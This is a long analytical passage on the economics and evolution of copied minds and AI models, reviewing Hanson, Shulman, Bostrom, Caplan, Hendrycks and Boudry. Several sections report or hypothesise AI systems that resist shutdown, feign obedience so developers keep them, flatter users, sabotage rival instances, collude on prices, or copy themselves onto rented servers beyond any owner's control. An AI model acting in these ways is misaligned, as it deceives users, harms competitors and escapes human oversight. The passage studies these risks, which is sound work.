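Hanson cited Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) for the general claim that values evolve towards maximum growth. They modelled a population whose size depends on how much its members work, save and consume, to find which preferences would survive natural selection. In the model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness the available resources allow, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

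The surviving types also follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, which gives every generation the highest level of consumption that can last. A standard textbook version shows how it works. Let each worker have capital k and produce k^b, and let u be the fraction of capital that people must set aside each year to replace worn-out equipment and to equip new workers. What remains for consumption is

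k^b − u · k

Consumption is largest when b · k^(b−1) = u, which means saving a fraction b of output, or 30 percent if b is 0.3. If people save less, their descendants will have too little equipment. If they save more, maintaining the extra equipment will use more output than it adds. In a Malthusian population, consumption also feeds children, so a lineage that saves too much or too little ends up supporting fewer descendants.

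One way a population could stay above subsistence is for people to marry late and have few children. Hansson and Stuart's model implies that this restraint will not last if it leaves people with fewer descendants in the long run and some people inherit less of it.

Real people do not fit the model very well. In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins (2013) noted that saving in rich Western countries was well below the golden-rule level, while some Asian countries came closer. The model describes where selection would eventually lead in a stable environment, and human environments have changed much faster than human preferences. In *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, Collins, Baer and Weber (2016) reviewed later work and found that the predicted degree of patience depends on the details of the model. In one model, risks that threaten a whole population at once favour people who care less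 about the future. They concluded that evolutionary theory had given economists little help in choosing a particular rate.

The case for patience may be stronger for copies than for humans. The review describes a 1994 analysis by Alan Rogers in which parents value a benefit to the next generation half as much as one to themselves, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes. This corresponds to an interest rate of about 2 percent a year. A copy inherits everything from its original, so this reason for favouring the present disappears. Hanson made a similar argument in 1997.

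Hansson and Stuart also found that harsh environments select for people who like to work and save. This supports Hanson's general picture, but the hard-working types in their model live in thinly populated places with plenty of capital per person, unlike a crowded world of copies. Hanson's specific list of traits therefore depends more on his own reasoning about upload labour than on their result.

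### Lenders and employers as breeders

The people who paid for copies could speed up selection by testing for the best minds first. In the earlier calculation, a type that started as 1 in 10,000 needed 926 generations to spread. A lender who tested 10,000 candidates at $100 each could find it for $1 million, or only $10 a copy if the lender then financed 100,000 copies.

Hanson expected investors to look for the few capable people with the most extreme and "pliable" values, since those borrowers would be the most likely to repay. Investors might also try to change people's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, repeating each experiment from the same starting point. He did not advocate such experiments, and suspected that human values were varied enough to make them unnecessary. But he thought that if such methods worked, someone would probably use them.

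Darwin distinguished between breeders who choose deliberately, people who keep the animals they like without planning to change the breed, and nature, where nobody chooses. Deliberate selection can favour traits that would be fatal in the wild. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give the example of dogs bred to be meek and obedient, where aggressive animals are often killed or prevented from breeding.

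A lender's choices would probably resemble those of blind selection, because a borrower who earns more and spends less can both repay a loan and pay for copies. An owner's choices could differ. An owner does not need a copy's consent, so the copy need not consider its life worth living. A strong attachment to life might even be a disadvantage, because such a worker could resist being switched off. Patience with money would be useless to a worker that has no money, although the owner would need that patience. The most useful of Hanson's traits to an owner would be low cost, little unproductive spending and indifference to deletion.

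Owners who choose which copies to multiply can select only for what they observe, so they may favor traits they did not intend. An employer that copies the lawyers who finish the most contracts may end up with lawyers who work carelessly. Better tests would help, but a copy that learned how the employer graded them could prepare for the tests instead of the job.

### Selection among AI models

The many thousands of running copies of one AI model have identical trained values, so selection among them changes nothing unless they learn different things or receive different instructions. Selection acts mainly between models, and Hendrycks argues that the three conditions for natural selection hold there. Models vary because developers build different systems and customers adapt them to different jobs. New models inherit traits because developers modify old ones, imitate successful competitors,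 and reuse data and designs even when they train from scratch. He counts the models that customers and firms adopt most widely as the fittest.

Selection can act on models even if they never reproduce. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* show how the mix of types in a population can change because some members last longer than others. A company has a similar effect when it keeps its best models in service and retires the rest.

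Hendrycks predicts that competition will favour AI systems that are "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company might replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with the looser instruction has more options and will sometimes earn more. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that isn't, and users may prefer a system that tells them what they want to hear, even when it is wrong.

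The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to support his argument, separates selection from changes that happen between one version and the next. Let z be a trait, f the factor by which the use of each type grows, f̄ the average of f, and Δz the change in the trait between a type and its successor. The change in the average trait is

Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(f · Δz)/f̄

The first term measures selection and is positive if types with more of the trait grow faster. The second term is zero when copying is exact, but not when developers retrain a model.

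Suppose two equally popular chatbots score 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale of flattery. Over a year, use of the blunt one grows by 10 percent and use of the flattering one by 50 percent. Selection raises the average score from 0.40 to 0.43. If both developers also retrain their chatbots to score 0.05 lower, the average falls to 0.38 despite selection. But a developer who notices that flattery attracts users could retrain its model to flatter more, and then selection and retraining would both raise the average.

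Hendrycks's argument is strongest where developers' incentives favour the same trait as selection does. Boudry and Friederich mainly criticise how it handles cases where the two differ. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but these are only minimum requirements, which dog breeding also meets. They think Hendrycks defines natural selection to include deliberate breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. When they wrote, humans decided which systems to build, copy and release, which Boudry and Friederich compared to domestication.

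They also describe several ways AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so there are no clearly separate lines of descent. Engineers can make large changes whose effects they partly understand, instead of waiting for many small random changes. Competition also does not always reward dangerous products. Air travel became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and accidents damaged an airline's reputation.

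The comparison with airlines works best for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. A passenger has every reason to avoid an unsafe airline, but a company may be happy with an AI system that cheats its competitors, and customers may enjoy flattery that harms them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than aircraft and has far more uses. They also acknowledge that a domesticated system need not be safe, since an army could deliberately breed AI systems to kill.

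A selfish AI might also pretend to be obedient so that developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selection to produce that selfishness, each version would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers noticing and correcting the change. This is a good reply to a purely Darwinian argument, although they accept that training could produce a deceptive AI in some other way.

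A Malthusian outcome does not require selfish AI workers. Owners who keep whichever models do the most work per dollar will end up with cheap, tireless ones, even if those models are obedient. Domesticated populations can also be enormous. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of total mammal weight. Their criticism therefore gives reason to think a takeover by selfish AI is less likely, but little reason to expect AI workers to cost more than necessary.

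### Selection without a breeder

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) draws on biology and decades of experiments with evolving software. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. An AI agent that copied itself onto rented servers and paid for them with its own earnings would be in an ecosystem scenario. No owner would be choosing which copies to keep, so the traits Hanson describes, including an attachment to continued existence, would matter again.

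HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, explains that such AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. The researchers consider this alarming because it would make evolution very fast. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection would then not be blind, because advanced AI systems designing their successors would choose with foresight, as human developers do. But a system that plans its successors can still have competitors. If one AI designs successors that enjoy long holidays and another designs successors that work all day, competition for hardware will favour the second, however carefully both planned.

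In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says the case that Darwinian selection could produce aggressive AI is better established than the more common argument that any intelligent system will seek power to reach its goals. He disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mostly because he thinks they overstate how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they note that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, and they argue that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions against irreversible harm.

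Better measurements could help settle this. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become capable of evolving, and proposes assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model. A study of selection would also have to follow a trait across several versions and separate the effect of customers' choices from that of retraining, as the Price equation does. Rising use of a model with some trait is by itself weak evidence of selection for that trait, because customers may have chosen the model for its price.

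It is also unclear how fast selection among AI systems would be. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves thousands of times an hour, with millions of generations in a human lifetime. Instructions and stored notes could change at that speed, but training a large model takes much longer. If each developer released one new model every six months, a type with a 1 percent advantage would need more than 450 years to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half of the population. A type that grew ten times as fast as its competitors would need two years. For trained models, large differences that customers notice are therefore likely to matter much more than small ones that accumulate slowly.

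### What could weaken selection

Selection uses up the variation it works on, and it stops once everyone belongs to the best type. A type with a 1 percent advantage gains about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when it makes up half the population, but only about a ten-thousandth of a point when it makes up 1 in 10,000 or all but 1 in 10,000. If copying were exact and nobody changed afterwards, selection could produce nothing better than the best worker among the minds people had already scanned or trained.

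Hanson's predictions require little more than this, since a few uploads with extreme values would be enough. He expected further change to be limited by how far people's values could drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. Bostrom names several sources of new variation that checking the file would not prevent, including learning, added abilities, contact with new ideas, and combinations of parts from different minds. Preventing all of them might require a completely static society. Employers could come close to this within their own workforce by starting every copy from the same saved file and never saving what it learned, but they would also lose any improvements.

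Copies could also try to protect their values. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload that wants to modify itself first appoints a trusted copy with the power to reverse the change if it judges that the original would not have approved of the result. Such a pact could stop a family from changing, but it would not protect the family's share of the population. If a family with fixed values grew 1 percent more slowly than its competitors because it insisted on more leisure, it would fall from 9,999 in 10,000 to half the population in the same 926 generations.

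Some customers may pay more for a doctor who is kind or a teacher who loves the subject, and the types with these traits will then multiply. Different jobs can also support different types. Collins and colleagues describe a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which trade preserves genetic variety because each type can specialise in what it does relatively well. A population of copies could therefore include many kinds of mind, although each kind would still face competition from cheaper versions of itself.

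Markets reward a trait only if somebody pays for it. Bostrom points out that people may all want certain kinds of minds to exist far in the future and still fail to support them. If a million people each valued this at $100 a year, it would be worth $100 million a year to them together. But each person's $100 would make almost no difference, so most might spend the money on something else. A patient who wants a kind doctor has a better reason to pay, because the patient gets the benefit. How much such preferences influence selection depends on how much of the economy's spending comes from people who have them. If humans keep a large share of the world's wealth, their tastes could support a great many copies. If most spending comes from copies that need only hardware and power, markets will reward kindness only if it raises output.

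## Copy families that act as one, and owners who restrict copying

Selection can favour whole families of copies as well as individual minds. A family whose members put its aims before their own survival might produce more than one whose members do not. It might also be able to stop multiplying while its work still sells for more than the running cost, which independent copies cannot do.

### Shulman's superorganisms

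In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that brain emulations would face strong evolutionary pressure to form such families. He noted that people's output varies a great deal, since they slow down when tired, distracted or bored, and do nothing while asleep. A family of emulations could regularly save a good worker's state and find the saved state from which she worked best. For each short job, it would start a copy from that state, delete the copy when it finished, and give the hardware to a fresh one. For a longer job, it would save a new state after a copy had learned the background, and start later copies from there.

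Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. In the earlier example, a copy that rested for half the day cost $2 per hour worked. Copies that always start fresh need no rest, which lowers the cost to $1. If they also work 50 percent faster, they can do an ordinary copy's hour of work for 67 cents. If they have to spend 20 minutes of every hour catching up on recent events, that rises to $1, still half the ordinary copy's cost.

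He expected training to bring even larger gains. A family could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or surgery. Most such changes would do harm, but a few might help. Suppose different methods change a copy's output at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The best of 1,000 copies would then be about 16 percent better than the average, and the best of a million about 24 percent better. Ten rounds with 1,000 copies each would multiply output by about 4.5 if every round offered as much room for improvement as the first. This estimate is probably too high, because later rounds are unlikely to offer as much room and the copy with the top test score may partly have been lucky.

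The same methods could produce copies with trustworthy motives. Before making more copies, a family could test a saved copy's loyalty in staged situations and inspect its software. Experience might later change what a copy cares about, so the family would delete each one after a limited time and replace it with a new one made from the same saved state. Any number of copies could then work with identical motives, and they could cooperate even where no court would enforce an agreement.

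All of this requires copies that accept deletion, because a copy that cared mainly about its own future would try to escape. Shulman expected superorganisms to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market, since small productivity advantages matter so much near subsistence.

### Why a copy might accept deletion

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is "Relation R", psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than personal identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering what one did yesterday. Continuity means overlapping chains of these links, which can connect an old woman to a childhood she has forgotten. In Parfit's teletransporter example, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. The copy has all her memories and plans, so if the machine is an acceptable kind of cause for this continuity,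 she has lost nothing that matters. Shulman cites a 2009 PhilPapers survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, while slightly fewer thought that she dies.

Deletion after a day's work is a harder case, because the traveller has a successor who remembers everything, while the next copy of a deleted worker starts from the old saved state and remembers nothing of that day. Shulman acknowledges that the survey asked only about a person's "descendants", not "copy-siblings", so a philosopher who would step into the machine might still refuse to be a short-lived worker. To accept the job, she would also have to believe that losing a day matters little when someone almost identical carries on, as in Hanson's comparison with a forgotten party.

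Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. Even a fairly selfish original could create a family of copies loyal to each other. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other, and she can train them to do so.

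A few productive originals with such views could supply a large market, but their copies might not keep these views when deletion was near. A copy that has worked for a month has more to lose than one that has run for ten minutes, because it may have friendships and plans that no other copy shares.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 blog post, Hanson replied that shared values cost more and achieve less than Shulman assumed. He pointed out that in species and human organisations, loyalty is often strong on a small scale, as in a team or a firm, but much weaker across a nation or the world. He also doubted that a mind's values are like a small file, separate from the rest of the mind, that every copy could carry. If parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart too, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive.

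Regular replacement could also lose specialized skills, because copies assigned to different tasks would learn different things and there may be no easy way to merge their minds. A family that always returned to a single saved state would have a worker who was best on average but might be much worse at each job than a specialist. The family could save a separate state for each job, but then it would have to check the loyalty of every specialist, which is the expense Hanson had in mind.

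His other main objection is that contracts and property rights can provide most of the same gains. An em could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay to live. Ems would already need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by other families, and extending those rights within a family would cost little more. Accepting such a deal peacefully takes much less devotion than Shulman's superorganisms require.

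Hanson conceded that training has a natural scale. All the workers doing some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained em, and they would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. Shulman thought it would, and gave the example of a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned people would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

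Hanson's objection is strongest for ordinary work, where a contract could cover both the short job and the deletion afterward. Contracts are less useful in war, in politics or against pirates, because there may be nobody to enforce them. The disagreement matters less for wages than it seems to, because a worker who accepts deletion under a contract costs the same to run as one who accepts it out of loyalty.

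### Whether instances of one AI model cooperate

Developers already run several instances of a model on one task, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes. Experiments on such instances only partly support Shulman's view.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves. The players could not communicate, but each knew the others ran the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, 0 a standard benchmark for players who cannot coordinate, and −1 the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. But when the players needed to choose differently, several smaller models scored below −0.5, because identical players tend to make identical choices. In team games with three options, nearly all the models tested fell below the benchmark,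 although the researchers left out the two strongest models to save money. The experiment had no groups of different models for comparison.

Other experiments suggest that a partner's habits matter more than its ancestry. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), large models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, whether they played their own copies or other large models. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Pairs that included a small, uncooperative model fell into mutual betrayal. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary results from the cooperative card game Hanabi. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. If playing with copies were a large advantage in itself, the mixed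 teams should have done worse. However, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when models cannot communicate, those from the same family coordinate better.

Copies of a model do not always cooperate, even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten instances of one model worked on tasks that required them to share information. Groups of o3-mini achieved 50 percent of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 achieved only 17 percent. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed sharply between versions from the same developer, so a copy family that upgraded its model could stop cooperating.

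What a model is told about its partners also affects how much it contributes. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four copies of a model each choose how much of a 10-point allowance to put into a common pool. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the common good, contributed as much as 2.5 points more if told that the others were copies of itself. Llama 4, when instructed to maximise its own score, contributed less if told the same. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

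Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied mixed groups of 9 to 25 agents. When the agents could see labels naming each other's model family, they split into factions, and their success rate in cooperative tasks fell from 96 to 81 percent. The agents still grouped by label when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. Because these models sided with any agent that shared their label, a real copy family would need proof of membership that outsiders could not forge.

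Instances of one model can also have opposing goals. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three instances to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and the instances began to sabotage one another. With the model Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, but with two older models most runs ended by force or never settled. Shulman's emulations would carry their aims in the saved state, whereas current AI models take many of theirs from instructions. An owner could give every instance the same instructions, but when many customers use a model, they will give its instances many conflicting ones.

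*CoopEval* (2026) also gives some support to Hanson's view that rules can substitute for shared values. Every modern model tested defected throughout when the games gave it no incentive to cooperate. Mechanisms that made cooperation advantageous increased it among different models, and competitive selection then increased it further.

### Holding numbers down for profit

Anyone who controls every copy of a skilled mind has a reason to stop copying before its pay falls to the cost of running it, because each new copy lowers the price of the other copies' work.

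In the square-root example, N copies for each original lawyer earn 50/√N dollars an hour apiece and cost $2 to run, so their total profit per hour is

N · (50/√N − 2) = 50√N − 2N

This is largest when √N = 12.5, or N ≈ 156. The price is then $4 and the profit $312.50. With free copying, N would reach 625 and the profit would be zero. More generally, if c is the running cost and ε the elasticity of demand, the most profitable price is

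c · ε/(ε − 1)

An elasticity of 1.25 would give a price of $10. If the elasticity is 1 or less, the owner gains from every price increase until customers find a substitute.

In 1994, Hanson expected some families to centralize decisions about copying, so that members could not freely copy themselves, while in others informal pressure might be enough. Each member has a reason to break the rule, since at $4 a new copy earns $2 more than it costs. Shulman's superorganism would have an advantage, because its members could refrain from copying without a court forcing them to.

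The extra $2 goes to whoever owns the lawyers, so the copies may not live any better. A copy family that owns itself could spend the money on leisure, but Shulman expected a superorganism to spend it on more experiments or other projects.

### Rivals, pirates and open models

The profit shrinks quickly as equally good suppliers enter. The table assumes that each owner chooses how many copies to run while taking the others' numbers as given.

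| Owners of equally good lawyers | Price per hour | Total profit per original lawyer, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $312.50 |
| 2 | $2.67 | $234 |
| 5 | $2.22 | $113 |
| 10 | $2.11 | $59 |

If the owners undercut each other's prices instead, two are enough to bring the price down to about $2.

Owners might avoid this by colluding, and software that sets prices could do it for them. In Anthropic's experiments, three to eight competing sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched prices through a public board. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two similar, patient AI sellers kept prices 22 or 57 percent above the competitive level, depending on the model. The same markups would raise the lawyers' price to $2.44 or $3.14 an hour. Differences between sellers weakened the effect, although a difference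 in model size alone did not. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that mixing models from different developers does not in itself reduce collusion. But in a real market, high prices attract new sellers.

The skill must therefore be hard to reproduce. Suppose the market began with 1,000 human lawyers and a rival could train an equally good digital lawyer for $1 million. As one of two owners, the rival would earn about $117,000 an hour and recover its investment in less than nine hours. Only the fear of a price war, or some obstacle such as a patent or the need for a very rare talent, would keep the rival out of the market.

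Theft could end the restriction even without a rival. If someone stole one copy and doubled it every week while the owner kept its number of copies constant, the price in this market would fall from $4 to $2 in about 19 weeks. Shulman thought the incentive for piracy would be unprecedented, because labour costs businesses far more than any software does today. Patents and copyright might help, but he saw great ethical and practical difficulties in applying them to minds. Hanson imagined uploads so afraid of theft that they kept their brains in skulls rigged to self-destruct and avoided travelling as data without strong encryption.

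Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run as many copies as they like without stealing anything. This limits what the owner of a closed model can charge. If an open model costs $2 an hour to run and does 80 percent as much work per hour as a closed one, customers can get an hour's worth of the closed model's work for $2.50, and the owner cannot charge much more than that. If the open model does only 40 percent as much, the limit rises to $5, and the owner can charge the full monopoly price of $4.

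### How long a lead lasts

The AI market of 2025 and 2026 offers indirect evidence on how long an owner can charge more than the running cost. In Emberson and Roodman's study, the price of matching a new model's test score fell by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. If the later rate reflects only falling costs, and costs fell at that same rate from the start, then the ratio of price to cost initially halved every three months (0.34/0.68 = 0.5). At that pace, a model that first sold for four times its running cost would sell for twice its cost after three months and close to cost after six.

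Six months is a rough guess. Costs may also fall fastest for new abilities, because engineers have had the least time to make them efficient. Competitors did not necessarily force prices down, since both models in the study's example of a science question came from OpenAI. The study also does not show how much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models. A better test would compare the price of a closed model with the cost of running an open one that does the same work as well.

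A developer can keep earning a premium by releasing a better model before the last one loses its lead. Its profits could then last for years, while work that older models can do would still sell for close to the cost of running them.

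## Whether human-like minds and good lives would survive

Even in pleasant surroundings, a copy that earns only its running cost could be happy or miserable, or could feel nothing at all. Hanson expects something close to a happy person. Bostrom warns that competition could eventually produce workers without joy, or without consciousness. They disagree partly because Hanson considers only the period soon after the first emulations, while Bostrom considers the long-run effects of competition.

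### Daily life in *The Age of Em*

Like his 1994 essay, Hanson's book assumes that brain emulation arrives before other human-level AI, and it applies standard social science to the result. *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent whether or not they do.

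A typical em in Hanson's account is a copy of one of about 1,000 exceptionally productive people. It has 50 or more years of experience and thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences a year in less than nine hours. It works perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, usually in a virtual office. Employers often copy whole teams at once, and team members socialise mostly with one another and end or retire together. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson expects ems to identify less with their individual personalities and more with their teams than people do.

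Hanson calls the short-lived copies that do most of the work "spurs", and many of their tasks take only about an hour. He bases this length on studies of tiredness, in which mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 percent a minute during rest. People therefore need a break every hour or two, so a copy that ends after an hour can work without one.

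Hanson expects ems with free time to spend it in very comfortable, beautiful virtual settings where everyone looks spectacular. He expects them to keep forming couples, though some might suppress sexual desire to save time. Their values would resemble those of farming societies, with more respect for honour, religion and hard work and less interest in leisure, travel and variety. Work groups under pressure would swear at and tease one another, as people do now.

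After a few centuries of experience, an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, but the em can retire cheaply by running slowly. In Alexander's example, running at normal speed costs $100 a year. An em with $10 invested at 1 percent earns 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed and experience one week every 19 years. This retirement could be very short, because Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two of calendar time and says little about what follows. An em that retired at the start would experience 9 to 18 hours of retirement before the era ended.

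### Why Hanson expects ems to be glad to exist

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's reasons for thinking that poverty need not make ems unhappy. Hanson expects ems to live without hunger or pain, and he expects automation to leave most of them with jobs that offer some mental challenge. He adds that poverty hurts today partly because it marks people as inferior, which it would do much less where nearly everyone is poor.

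Hanson also argues that productive people tend to be happier, so an economy that copies the most productive people would copy many happy ones. The copies would come from people who like hard work and do not greatly miss leisure.

Surveys give some support to the claim that the poor can be happy. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom 2014), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, reports that people worldwide rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and that living in a richer country raises well-being only a little. But the poor people in such surveys usually have families and some free time, which competition among copies might take away. In *Superintelligence 18*, one participant doubted that luxurious surroundings could make up for much, since their benefit soon levels off. Another replied that happiness depends less on luxury than on having something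 to be enthusiastic about, which devoted workers would have.

Hanson notes that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan answered that no middle-class parent would feel better on hearing that their child faced the same fate. On Econlib, he accused Hanson of "sweet grapes", or trying to persuade people that they will like a frightening future once they have it. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had offered the history as something to bear in mind, not as reassurance.

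Hanson asks readers to see the em era through its residents' eyes before rejecting it, just as a parent should study a child's life before disowning the child. He argues that present-day disgust may be a poor guide, since foragers despised the ways of farmers and farmers despised those of industrial society. Alexander accepts the history but not the conclusion. He points out that *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment, and argues that people may defend their own values even if they know those values are local and arbitrary.

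The residents' approval is also weaker evidence that their lives are good than it would be today. If employers copy only people who like such a life, nearly everyone will praise it, even if few of today's humans could bear it.

### Caplan's robot-like workers

Caplan thinks Hanson's own premises lead to a much less human society than Hanson describes. If employers copy only a tiny fraction of humanity, he asks, why wouldn't they choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint? Much of Hanson's detail about love, status and culture comes from the behaviour of ordinary people and would not apply to such workers.

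In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan estimates that at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book are wrong if employers would copy robot-like people and treat them as slaves. Hanson asked him to test this on five random pages. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 63 percent from Caplan's own list and thought half of those errors arose only because Caplan took "robot-like" literally, for example by supposing that ems never disagree.

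Hanson's main reply is that his ems, working twelve hours a day, six days a week, would work about as much as some humans have. Their 72-hour week is within the average of 68 to 75 hours that men in the United States, France and Germany worked between about 1820 and 1850, and nobody doubts that those men had human personalities. This is a fair answer on working hours, but it does less to show that employers would be content with workers like these. Those men went home to families, and a more single-minded worker might have been worth more.

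Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether threats of pain would make ems work better. Hanson had written that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan thinks they avoid it because free workers would quit. Hanson answers that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour. He considers the few hundred most productive people alive today the best model for ems, and doubts that torture would make any of them more productive in the long run. His evidence applies best to copies that do research or manage others. Threats might work better on copies that check forms all day, because that work would need less initiative.

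In a later statement of his view, Caplan predicted that most ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", partly because most people would not regard ems as human, and their laws would reflect this. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, so an owner could control what an em does and keep what it earns without hurting it.

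Concern for productivity limits cruelty only among people who need to make a profit. In a comment published with a debate between Hanson and Hughes (2006), Giulio Prisco warned that some people would torture uploads for fun. A sadist with a stolen copy would pay only its running cost, so cheap hardware would make such crimes easier. Hanson lists torture among the reasons most ems would fear being stolen.

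### How far competition could simplify a mind

Alexander doubts that Hanson's ems would stay human for long. Hanson's book allows "tweaks", small changes to an emulated brain that work like drugs. Alexander expects employers to use them almost at once to suppress sexual desire. Employers could also apply stimulants only to the brain regions where they help, without harming a body, and raise the dose when a worker's mind wandered. He worries most that employers could control the brain's reward centre, which he thinks would be worse than slavery for the worker. He sees little difference between machines and workers altered in all these ways, and is not sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

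In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that this underrates how useful human traits are. They evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to adapt them than to remove them. Workers who take breaks produce more, even when they are already well motivated. A wandering mind finds hidden problems, and love and sex help to maintain relationships. People who attend to colleagues and office politics often overtake those who think only about their task. Hanson adds that Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job, is the kind of person an em economy would copy with few changes.

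Most of these benefits take time to appear. They are a good reason to keep a manager's mind human, but a spur that exists for an hour has no career to advance and few relationships to maintain. Employers might keep spurs human only because nobody knows how to remove the traits that spurs don't need. Hanson assumes this. He thinks brains are so complex that ems would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity, although their interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken. The mental features that support social life, or that humans share with most mammals, would last longest.

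This assumption has to hold for a long time. If ems think a thousand times faster than humans, a year or two of calendar time gives them 1,000 to 2,000 years of experience, and some of them would presumably study brains. A reader of Hanson's blog argued that a version of an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing could take over a whole industry, and its designers could collect a share of the wages.

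### Bostrom's two scenarios

In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, engineers can isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts can then rent time on an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own ability to calculate. Later it hires a language module to express its thoughts, and an "executive-module" that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages everyone to adopt the standard. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose out over time.

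The result could be a wealthy and very complex society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its members to companies and states, which contain people but do not feel anything themselves. We value such organisations because they serve people, and this society would contain nobody who could benefit.

The scenario depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind would not be the most efficient. They might be, for example, if a mathematics module works well only with a language module designed to fit it. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The second assumption is that a large network of modules would lack consciousness. If it had some unfamiliar kind of experience, the loss would be smaller and much harder to judge.

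In Bostrom's other scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers stay conscious but lose the things that make life worth having, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. The fittest worker might do only intense, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

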